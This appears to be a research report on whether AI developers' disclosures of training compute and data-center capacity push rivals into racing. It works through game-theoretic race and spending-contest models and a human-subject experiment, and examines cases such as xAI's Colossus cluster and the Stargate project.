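Epoch AI thinks training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, so OpenAI's chip count could mean a run anywhere from the size of Grok 4's to nine times that size.

Even the chip count can confuse people. Nvidia packs 72 of these GPUs into a rack, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned both chips and racks in a post about Astra. In *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), PC Gamer took him to mean 100,000 racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs. The same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", which confirms that the figure counts GPUs.

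A specialist could have estimated how many chips the site could hold without OpenAI's help. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building in Abilene, Texas, and estimated it at 147 megawatts. One building could hold roughly 50,000 to 60,000 GB200s, depending on how much of that power goes to cooling and other overheads. Two buildings could therefore hold Astra's chips. The new information for a rival was that OpenAI had used that many chips in a single run.

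### Why one total says less than it did

For several years the biggest model was usually the best, and training compute gave a fair ranking of developers. OpenAI used around a hundred times more compute for each new numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while outperforming it on tasks such as coding.

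Developers train a model in two stages. *Pre-training* teaches it to predict text from an enormous collection of text. *Post-training* then shapes how the model uses what it learned, increasingly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million.

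OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training data to do so while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and the figures it relied on are uncertain.

OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI had published only the compute used in GPT-5's final training run when it released the model in August 2025, a rival might have wrongly concluded that the company was slowing down.

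Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could expand reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, but only while it is a small part of total training compute. After that, further growth requires a larger total. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits this forecast, but without a published total, outsiders cannot tell how much larger it was.

Training is also becoming a smaller part of the competition between developers. Models that reason at length do better with more *inference*, which means running a finished model. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used more compute for research and development than for inference in 2024, but divided it about equally between them in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing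 capacity grew 2.6 times. A developer could improve its products substantially in that time without any change in its training figure.

The value of a FLOP also changes with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes the falling cost of a given level of performance to chips that deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In one study of image classification, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months. Assuming language models improved at the same rate, a rival could match a two-year-old run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with about 8 × 10^25. A rival that budgeted for the older figure would spend about six times what it needed to.

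Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors also benefit from efficiency gains, so they can stay ahead and usually reach new capabilities first. A rival therefore still has reason to care how much compute a competitor will have, even if it can no longer infer a model's quality from its total training compute.

People also disagree about what belongs in the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count everything a project consumed, including discarded training runs, the making of training data, and any larger "teacher" model whose outputs trained the final one. They would exclude openly available models made by others, and work done solely to reduce risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only the end-to-end training run, without discarded branches, which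 Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. They cite DeepSeek's cost figure of under $6 million for its V3 model as misleadingly narrow because it left out the teacher.

A developer's choice of what to count can change its published compute figure more than measurement error does. Suppose a model's final training run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, abandoned runs used 2 × 10^26, and its teacher model took another 4 × 10^26. The developer could defend publishing either 4 × 10^26 or 10^27. A company that wants to look frugal will prefer the lower figure, and one raising money to build the largest clusters may prefer the higher. Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that an auditor can check, which would let a regulator see what a figure includes. If published, those reports would also give rivals a much clearer view of how the developer works.

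### What a rival learns from one number

As an illustration, suppose a rival is estimating the compute used in a competitor's latest training run. Its median estimate is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it is 90 percent confident that the true figure is within a factor of four of that, between 1.25 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is more precise than Epoch AI's "likely" grade, but the extra precision seems reasonable for a company that buys data and shares suppliers with the competitor.

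To turn a factor of four into time, assume that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year:

ln 4 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fourfold increase again takes about ten months. The 90 percent range for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, so a fourfold increase could take between nine and twelve months.

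The growth rate for training compute is an average since 2020, though, and too few totals have been published for the newest models for outsiders to confirm that it held over the past year. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which is roughly consistent with that rate. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training compute can't grow faster than that forever. At 2.5-fold a year, a factor of four would represent eighteen months of growth.

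Suppose first that the competitor discloses 5 × 10^26. The rival's median estimate stays the same, but its uncertainty disappears. If its estimate followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the rival had seen about a one-in-five chance of a run at least twice as large and a one-in-twenty chance of one at least four times as large. It can now rule out both. A cautious company that had been budgeting for those possibilities has less reason to spend, so this disclosure could calm the race a little.

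If the figure is 2 × 10^27 instead, it is at the very top of the rival's range. A company whose largest run was 5 × 10^26 had thought it was level and now learns it is ten months behind in scale. People who worry about the race-signaling hazard have this case in mind.

A rival has usually seen the model already, so it can compare the disclosed compute with the model's performance. If the competitor needed four times as much compute as the rival expected, it has more chips than the rival thought and gets less out of each one. A rival short of money would take this badly, while one with plenty of chips and doubts about its own methods might be relieved. A surprisingly low figure would suggest that the competitor had found a more efficient training method, one worth looking for.

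A less certain rival would be less surprised by 2 × 10^27. If its estimate had a "speculative" range of a factor of 31 either way, it would have given a run that large or larger about a one-in-four chance. Its median estimate would still have to move by the same ten months. The effect of publishing therefore depends mainly on how far the true figure lies from what rivals expect, which a developer can only guess.

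### Past compute against future capacity

Announcing future capacity probably gives rivals a stronger race signal than disclosing a past training total, because they still have time to respond. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a rival that hears of a plan on the day it is decided can start building at almost the same time. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a past total falls behind the frontier by a factor of about 29 in the 2.1 years it takes to build such a site.

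In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) notes that companies may not want to publish when a training run will start and end, because competitors could change their own plans to beat those dates. He raises this as a possible commercial concern but doesn't test it.

Disclosing a past training total can tell rivals more than disclosing future capacity. Rivals' estimates of past totals are often wrong by a large factor, and they can't use satellite images to correct them. Future capacity is largely visible once construction starts. Epoch AI already lists Meta's Hyperion site as reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, against 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest known site today. If Meta announced the same figure, its competitors would learn very little. Plans can also slip. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin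 site in January 2025, so a careful rival discounts any announced capacity that isn't yet under construction.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang's post about Astra said OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, with "400K GPUs coming online next". He gave no date for the second figure, which sounds far more alarming than the first. OpenAI's total computing power had been quadrupling every year, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Rivals should therefore have expected a fourfold increase within about a year. If the new chips arrive within six months, OpenAI is well ahead of the trend, and disclosing that date would have told rivals something new. The supplier published both figures, so a developer that stays silent doesn't fully control what its rivals learn.

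An early announcement is also worth more to rivals when the builder is fast, because satellite images then give them much less warning. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI went from buying a warehouse to having about 200 megawatts of cooling in place in under six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took fifteen months to reach a comparable stage.

Rivals can see a site's size more easily than its purpose. SpaceX now rents out part of its capacity, and OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers. These uses cast doubt on Belfield's argument that it should become increasingly obvious where frontier training runs take place, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for such a run. A developer that says "this site will train our next model" therefore tells rivals something they could not have learned from the cooling equipment.

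Rivals learn something new when a developer reveals plans before breaking ground, or says when a site will open and how much of it one training run will use. They don't learn anything new from disclosures of capacity that is already under construction and visible from above. Among figures about the past, final-run compute is the most likely to surprise a rival, but the rival can't interpret it without knowing what the total includes. Annual capex and the power of a running site are the least likely to change anyone's plans, because competitors can already look them up or estimate them well enough.

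## What models and experiments predict rivals will do

If a developer publishes a figure that does surprise its rivals, they might cut corners on safety, spend more, give up, or carry on as before. Game theorists have modeled technology races to predict which they will do. In most models of AI races, competitors choose how careful to be, but their resources are fixed. Those models can help predict whether rivals will take less care, which is half of the race-signaling hazard, but predicting how much rivals will spend takes a different kind of model.

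### A race that the less careful team can win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

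A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as:

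s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With e = 1, a lead of Δ = 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it can't adjust its level of care to the gap. Its best level of care, given that the other team reasons the same way, is x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. Stronger teams take more care because they are probably ahead.

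Now let e = 1 and let capabilities run from 0 to 2. When capabilities are public, small gaps are likelier than large ones, and averaging the risk over all possible gaps gives:

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

When they are private, the stronger team wins with safety x/2, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives:

∫₀² (1 − x/2) × (x/2) dx = 1/3

Both results match the paper's general formulas, which also give the other entries in this table.

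| Capabilities range from | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 1/12 | 11/48 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. But this is an average over all pairs of teams, and the effect of knowing more depends on the gap between them. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk. Once both teams know how close they are, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead, the gap would be 1.1, and learning this would let the leader take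 full precautions, reducing the risk from 25 percent to zero.

With these settings, disclosure reduces the risk whenever the weaker team has less than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens half the time. It still increases the risk on average, because a lead of 1 is enough for complete safety and a bigger lead adds nothing, while a near-tie can remove almost all precautions. When capabilities only run from 0 to 1, no lead can exceed 1, so the gains and losses cancel and the average risk is 2/3 with or without disclosure.

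The result also depends on enmity (e). With e at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the formulas give a risk of 5/12 when capabilities are public and 5/9 when they are private, so publicity is safer. The number of competitors can matter far more than what they know. With five teams, e at 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the risk is about 67 percent either way, and publicity raises it by half a percentage point.

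### What changes when luck plays a part

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their competitors are two states, and the chance that state i beats state j depends on their scores, kᵢ and kⱼ:

chance that i wins = exp(m × kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

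The parameter m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

If two states are equally capable but one takes full precautions and the other takes none, the one taking none wins 73 percent of the time at m = 1, 95 percent at m = 3 and 99.8 percent at m = 6.

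Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower risk. States cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close, but compete less if they learn they are far apart. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6, and less dangerous below that.

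Luck in who wins the race reduces risk most when capabilities are public, because closely matched rivals know they are nearly tied. If cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, it stops being worth the danger, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the risk comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and a little luck changes their behavior less.

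At a threshold of 6, publicity does net harm only where a team that abandoned all precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival about 400 times out of 401. Even then the extra harm may be small. For the same capability range and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private. The threshold would change with enmity or the spread of capabilities, so 6 can't be applied as a constant to real races.

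The model predicts that publicity spurs close rivals, and the paper gives two historical cases. Before Sputnik, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower put a low priority on launching a satellite quickly. The public launch in October 1957 changed his mind, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the prediction, but they were picked to illustrate it, and one case of each kind can't test the model.

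*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models technology races, likewise predicts that a state well behind an only moderately hostile rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, a wide gap may instead raise the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of earlier work.

### Letting rivals choose how much to spend

A training-scale figure mostly reflects money and chips, which the models above treat as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that if states could choose their budgets in the model, their best choice may be to stay out of the race.

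Economists often model spending as a contest for a prize, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. This is called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that two firms spend a and b. The first firm's expected profit is:

100 × a ÷ (a + b) − a

If a firm spends a and its rival spends b, the firm should keep spending until one more unit adds one unit of expected winnings. For a prize worth 100, this happens when 100 × b ÷ (a + b)² = 1. If the firms are equal, each spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize.

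Now suppose one firm pays three times as much for each unit of effort, perhaps because it can't get the best chips. Both firms then spend 18.75, so total spending falls from 50 to 37.5. The advantaged firm gets 18.75 units of effort and the other gets 6.25, so the advantaged firm wins three times out of four. Both spend less than before, the weaker firm because its money buys so little effort and the stronger firm because it doesn't need to try as hard.

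To see what disclosure does here, suppose a firm with normal costs doesn't know whether its rival's costs are normal or triple, and thinks the two equally likely. The rival knows both firms' costs. Solving the contest again gives these results:

| Rival's true costs | Firm's spending before disclosure | Firm's spending after disclosure | Both firms' total before | Both firms' total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
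| Normal | 20.7 | 25 | 45.5 | 50 |
| Triple | 20.7 | 18.75 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

The rise from 20.7 to 25 is matching investment. The firm spends about a fifth more only because it has learned that its rival is an equal. When the firm learns that its rival is weak, it spends less, but the weak rival then has a better chance of winning and spends more, so total spending barely changes. Disclosure therefore raises total spending in this contest by about 5 percent on average, and nearly all of the increase comes from closely matched firms.

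Changing the firms' estimate of the prize has a much larger effect. If two equal rivals both learn that the prize is worth 200, each spends 50, twice as much as before. GPT-3's success may have persuaded Google and DeepMind that large language models were worth more than they had thought. A figure published with an impressive result can raise a rival's estimates of both the prize and the competition, and in this contest the higher prize accounts for most of the increase in spending.

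### Announcing capacity to keep rivals out

Industrial economics makes the more reassuring prediction that a firm can deter competitors by visibly and irreversibly building so much capacity that entering the market becomes unprofitable. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that in the older literature on research races, too, a firm that sees itself falling behind may become discouraged.

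The contest can show how deterrence would work. Suppose the second firm must pay 16 just to enter, for a research team and a site, and that the first firm commits its spending before the second decides:

- If the first firm commits 25, the second does best by also spending 25. It wins half the time and earns 50 − 25 − 16 = 9, so it enters.
- If the first firm commits 36, the second does best by spending 24. It wins 40 percent of the time and earns 40 − 24 − 16 = 0, so it has no reason to enter.

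If the first firm commits slightly more than 36, it deters the rival, keeps the whole prize and earns nearly 64, compared with 25 if the rival enters. Total spending also falls, from 50 plus the cost of entry to about 36.

Two conditions have to hold. One is that the first firm can't reverse its commitment. If the rival entered and spent 24, the first firm would rather cut spending to 25 than keep it at 36. A rival that expects that cut will ignore the announcement. Chips are a fairly weak commitment because their owner can use them for something else or rent them out, as SpaceX does.

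The other condition is that the rival hasn't already paid to enter. A firm that has its researchers and its first cluster in place can ignore the 16 it has already spent. Faced with a commitment of 36, it still earns 16 by spending 24, nearly the same amount it would have spent anyway. Announcing a huge cluster might therefore discourage a startup or a smaller state while hardly affecting OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

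The evidence for deterrence is thin, and one Cold War attempt at it failed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, but instead of giving up, the United States built up its missile force quickly. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to its own 40.

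Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the US missile buildup might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But their own numbers make it hard to explain the whole buildup as an attempt to match the Soviets. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it had learned it had misjudged them. That mistake may have started the program, but something else kept it going.

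The paper also suggests that the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 and the Soviet test of 1953 may have been meant to deter rivals. Its best example of a known gap discouraging entry is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil chose not to build nuclear weapons even though they had the technical ability. But those countries also received help with peaceful nuclear technology and risked international retaliation if they tried to build weapons, so the size of the gap was only one of their reasons.

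### Firms that watch each other as they go

Each competitor decides only once in Armstrong and colleagues' race, Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of it, and the spending contest. Real developers make new decisions every few months and watch what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that scale up a technology continuously until each decides to stop for good. Scaling raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In this model, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning money from what they have built.

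A firm prefers to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next step is larger than the chance of disaster that step adds. Above a certain level of technology, the extra profit is no longer worth the danger, even to a firm whose rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither ever goes past that level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

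Seeing each other does not remove the effect of competition, however. In one of their examples the firms compete for shares of a growing market. With values from the range the authors plot, the technology stops at a level of about 1.0 if market shares are fixed. If shares depend on who is ahead, it stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. (The units are arbitrary, and one unit is the progress a firm makes in one period at full speed.)

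If firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, the outcome can be much worse. The first to stop loses ground while the other keeps going, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, since neither could do better by stopping alone, and disaster is certain.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. When a firm can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, they may not stop early even though they otherwise would have. This happens only at intermediate levels of trust, and very fast detection prevents it.

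In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which came out two months later, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can see each other's progress perfectly. Whether they race depends on a summary measure of the danger called the effective hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, one in which both firms race at full speed and one in which they keep pace with safety research. With one set of parameter values, only racing can last when the effective hazard is below 0.5, and only keeping pace can last when it is above 1. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

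So firms with perfect information about each other will still race if the danger seems small to them. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest models until release. The longer the models stay hidden, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. This is a reason for more disclosure, at least where firms would like to slow down together.

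A published training total is a poor substitute for what firms observe in these models. It usually comes out months after the run ends, and it doesn't show whether the developer has since slowed down. Neither model includes a cost of development, so neither can predict how much anyone will spend.

### An experiment with human players

People may not reason as perfectly as the players in mathematical models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play competing companies in an online AI race. They analyzed the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs.

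In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Playing Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for playing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who went furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them.

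A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both players are better off if both are careful, but neither wants to be the only careful one. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe in the 60 percent group would average about 27. A player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would get just 5.4.

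Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two researchers then looked for other patterns, so their later findings are more tentative.

The clearest pattern was imitation. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9. This held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move.

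The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with more risk-taking when ahead. The paper cautions against interpreting these associations as causal.

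The experiment also didn't test disclosure, because every player could always see the opponent's last move, progress, points and accumulated risk. To find out whether showing progress makes people less careful, researchers would have to hide it from some pairs and compare them with the rest. Players responded most strongly to seeing an opponent take risks, which a FLOP count doesn't reveal. News that a rival had skipped its safety tests would be closer to what players saw.

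### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Some of the assumptions are reasonable. Developers watch each other closely, and precautions such as testing a model before release take time. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would stop if their rivals stopped, and the heads of two leading laboratories have said much the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers committed them to little, because competitors had made no such offer.

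The assumption of a single winner fits the AI market badly, because several companies sell competing models and a lead can be as short as the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Coming second is still valuable, so developers have less reason to make a desperate push for first place. They would have more reason if they came to believe that one of them was about to gain a lasting advantage, for example by automating its own research.

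A second-place developer can also cause harm, but in the basic models only the winner can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, both states became less careful, because each bore less of the harm caused by its own carelessness.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, and it is hard to estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. Frontier AI partly fits both descriptions. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error rate in advance, but GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run. The race's decisiveness is probably below 6, since a laboratory that dropped every precaution could hardly be certain of beating an equally capable rival.

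Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly observe, in a plain-language summary of their paper, that leading laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. Laboratories publish less now than they did then. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

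The assumption that budgets are fixed matters most for training-scale figures, and it is also the one that fits worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. But OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in a single year. A developer that learns it is behind can raise money and order chips instead of cutting corners to catch up, although it may do both.

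The models also exaggerate the effect of disclosure. They compare rivals who know nothing about each other with rivals who know everything, while a real rival may already have an estimate of a developer's training compute that is within a factor of four. Disclosing the total would sharpen that estimate, but compute is only part of capability, so the rival would still be unsure how far ahead or behind it was.

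The safety models and the spending contest both predict that disclosure is most dangerous when it shows closely matched rivals how close they are. If that is right, the developers nearest the frontier should have reacted most strongly to past announcements of clusters and budgets, and those far behind should have reacted little or dropped out.

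## What rivals did after large clusters and budgets were announced

If the models are right, news of a large cluster or budget should move the closest competitors most. Four cases since 2024 offer a partial test: xAI's Colossus cluster, the Stargate project, DeepSeek's cheap training run, and the spending plans of four big technology companies for 2026. Spending at the frontier rose after each of them, but it had been rising before too. To count as matching investment, a response should pass four checks:

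- The spending came after the news, and late enough for someone to have planned it. A company can sign a rental contract within weeks, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.
- A document or a statement from the company names the rival's scale as a reason.
- The company learned of that scale from the disclosure, and hadn't already learned it from the building, a supplier or a released model.
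- Customer demand, cheap capital or a new technical result doesn't explain the spending equally well.

A case that passes all four tests would show matching investment. A case that passes the first two but leaves doubt about the others is plausible. A case with no evidence of motive is unsupported, though it could still be true.

### Colossus

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk wrote that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online in Memphis, Tennessee. He said the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" and that the cluster would double to 200,000 chips within months. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* that no other single AI cluster was as large, and that xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on only about 15,000 H100s. Counting back 122 days gives early May, but Hetzner reports that xAI chose the site in June, so the build time is less exact than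 it looks.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to separating scale from results, because xAI hadn't yet released a model trained on the cluster. The Information still reported that the speed of construction had caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at OpenAI and other competitors. The Decoder, relaying The Information's sources, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feared Microsoft couldn't deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI. He had asked Microsoft to speed up work on a site in Wisconsin. OpenAI was also negotiating with Oracle to lease an entire data center in Abilene, Texas, which could reach nearly a gigawatt by mid-2026.

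So the timing fits, and there is a reported motive that names the rival. Both rest on unnamed sources speaking to a single outlet.

Altman seems to have worried more about how fast xAI built its cluster than about how large it was. Microsoft already planned to give OpenAI access to about 300,000 GB200 chips in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.53 H100s per GB200, that is about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times what Musk had announced. But those chips were over a year away, and xAI had just shown that it could fill a building in a few months, so a rival that knew only xAI's chip count would have had less reason to worry.

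The third check is harder to pass. Musk had been talking publicly about 100,000 chips since July, and the cluster stood in a former appliance factory near downtown Memphis. The local utility estimated that it would need up to 150 megawatts. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included (an assumption, though a common one), then:

150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 107,000 chips

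A competitor could have worked out the headline figure from the utility's estimate without hearing it from Musk, but would have found it harder to tell whether the chips were running.

The Information reports that employees of a competing data center company flew over xAI's building several times in a propeller plane, taking photographs. They noted the gas turbines that Musk had brought in for power and looked for clues about how xAI was cooling the servers. They wanted to know how xAI had done it, so the flight is better evidence of the recipe hazard than of race-signaling. It also shows that xAI gained little by guarding the site closely once it had advertised the result.

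OpenAI had reasons to look for more capacity that had nothing to do with Musk. It announced its first deal with Oracle in June 2024, before Colossus was running, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told shareholders that Microsoft wasn't providing computing power fast enough. OpenAI's growth also shows no clear break after Colossus. By its own figures, its capacity in gigawatts tripled in 2024, and it expected slightly faster growth in 2025. But contracts signed after Colossus would mostly have added capacity after 2025, so this is only weak evidence against an effect.

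Altman's request to Microsoft doesn't seem to have had much effect either. Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. The Abilene lease went ahead, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in July 2025, but by then they had many other reasons to sign.

Colossus plausibly led OpenAI to invest more to keep up. OpenAI's alarm is fairly well reported, and it most likely led the company to push its suppliers harder and sign its Abilene deal somewhat sooner, though nobody outside the company can say how much sooner. The visible construction and Musk's record of building quickly probably influenced OpenAI as much as the cluster's announced size did.

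One of the rivals that Colossus was meant to beat now uses it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* that Anthropic is renting capacity at the cluster, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 GPUs, to serve its paying subscribers. A competitor that responds to a big cluster by renting part of it isn't building another one, so counting each developer's capacity separately can overstate the total response.

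### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan under which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the investment would pay for about 13 gigawatts, more than 20 times OpenAI's capacity at the time.

Stargate's budget was new information when it was announced, but the press had reported OpenAI's talks about the first site, the flagship Abilene campus, the previous autumn. Rivals also had reason to doubt the budget. Within hours of the announcement, Musk wrote that the partners didn't have the money. Altman denied it, but rivals had little reason to match the budget if they believed Musk and expected it to fall short.

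The timing of other companies' spending announcements suggests that they weren't responses to Stargate. On 24 January, three days after Stargate was announced, Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, far more than the year before. Three days isn't long enough to plan such a budget, and Meta had already told investors in October to expect significant growth in spending. Microsoft announced its plan to spend about $80 billion before Stargate was announced. Alphabet and Amazon published larger budgets in early February, when they normally report their annual results.

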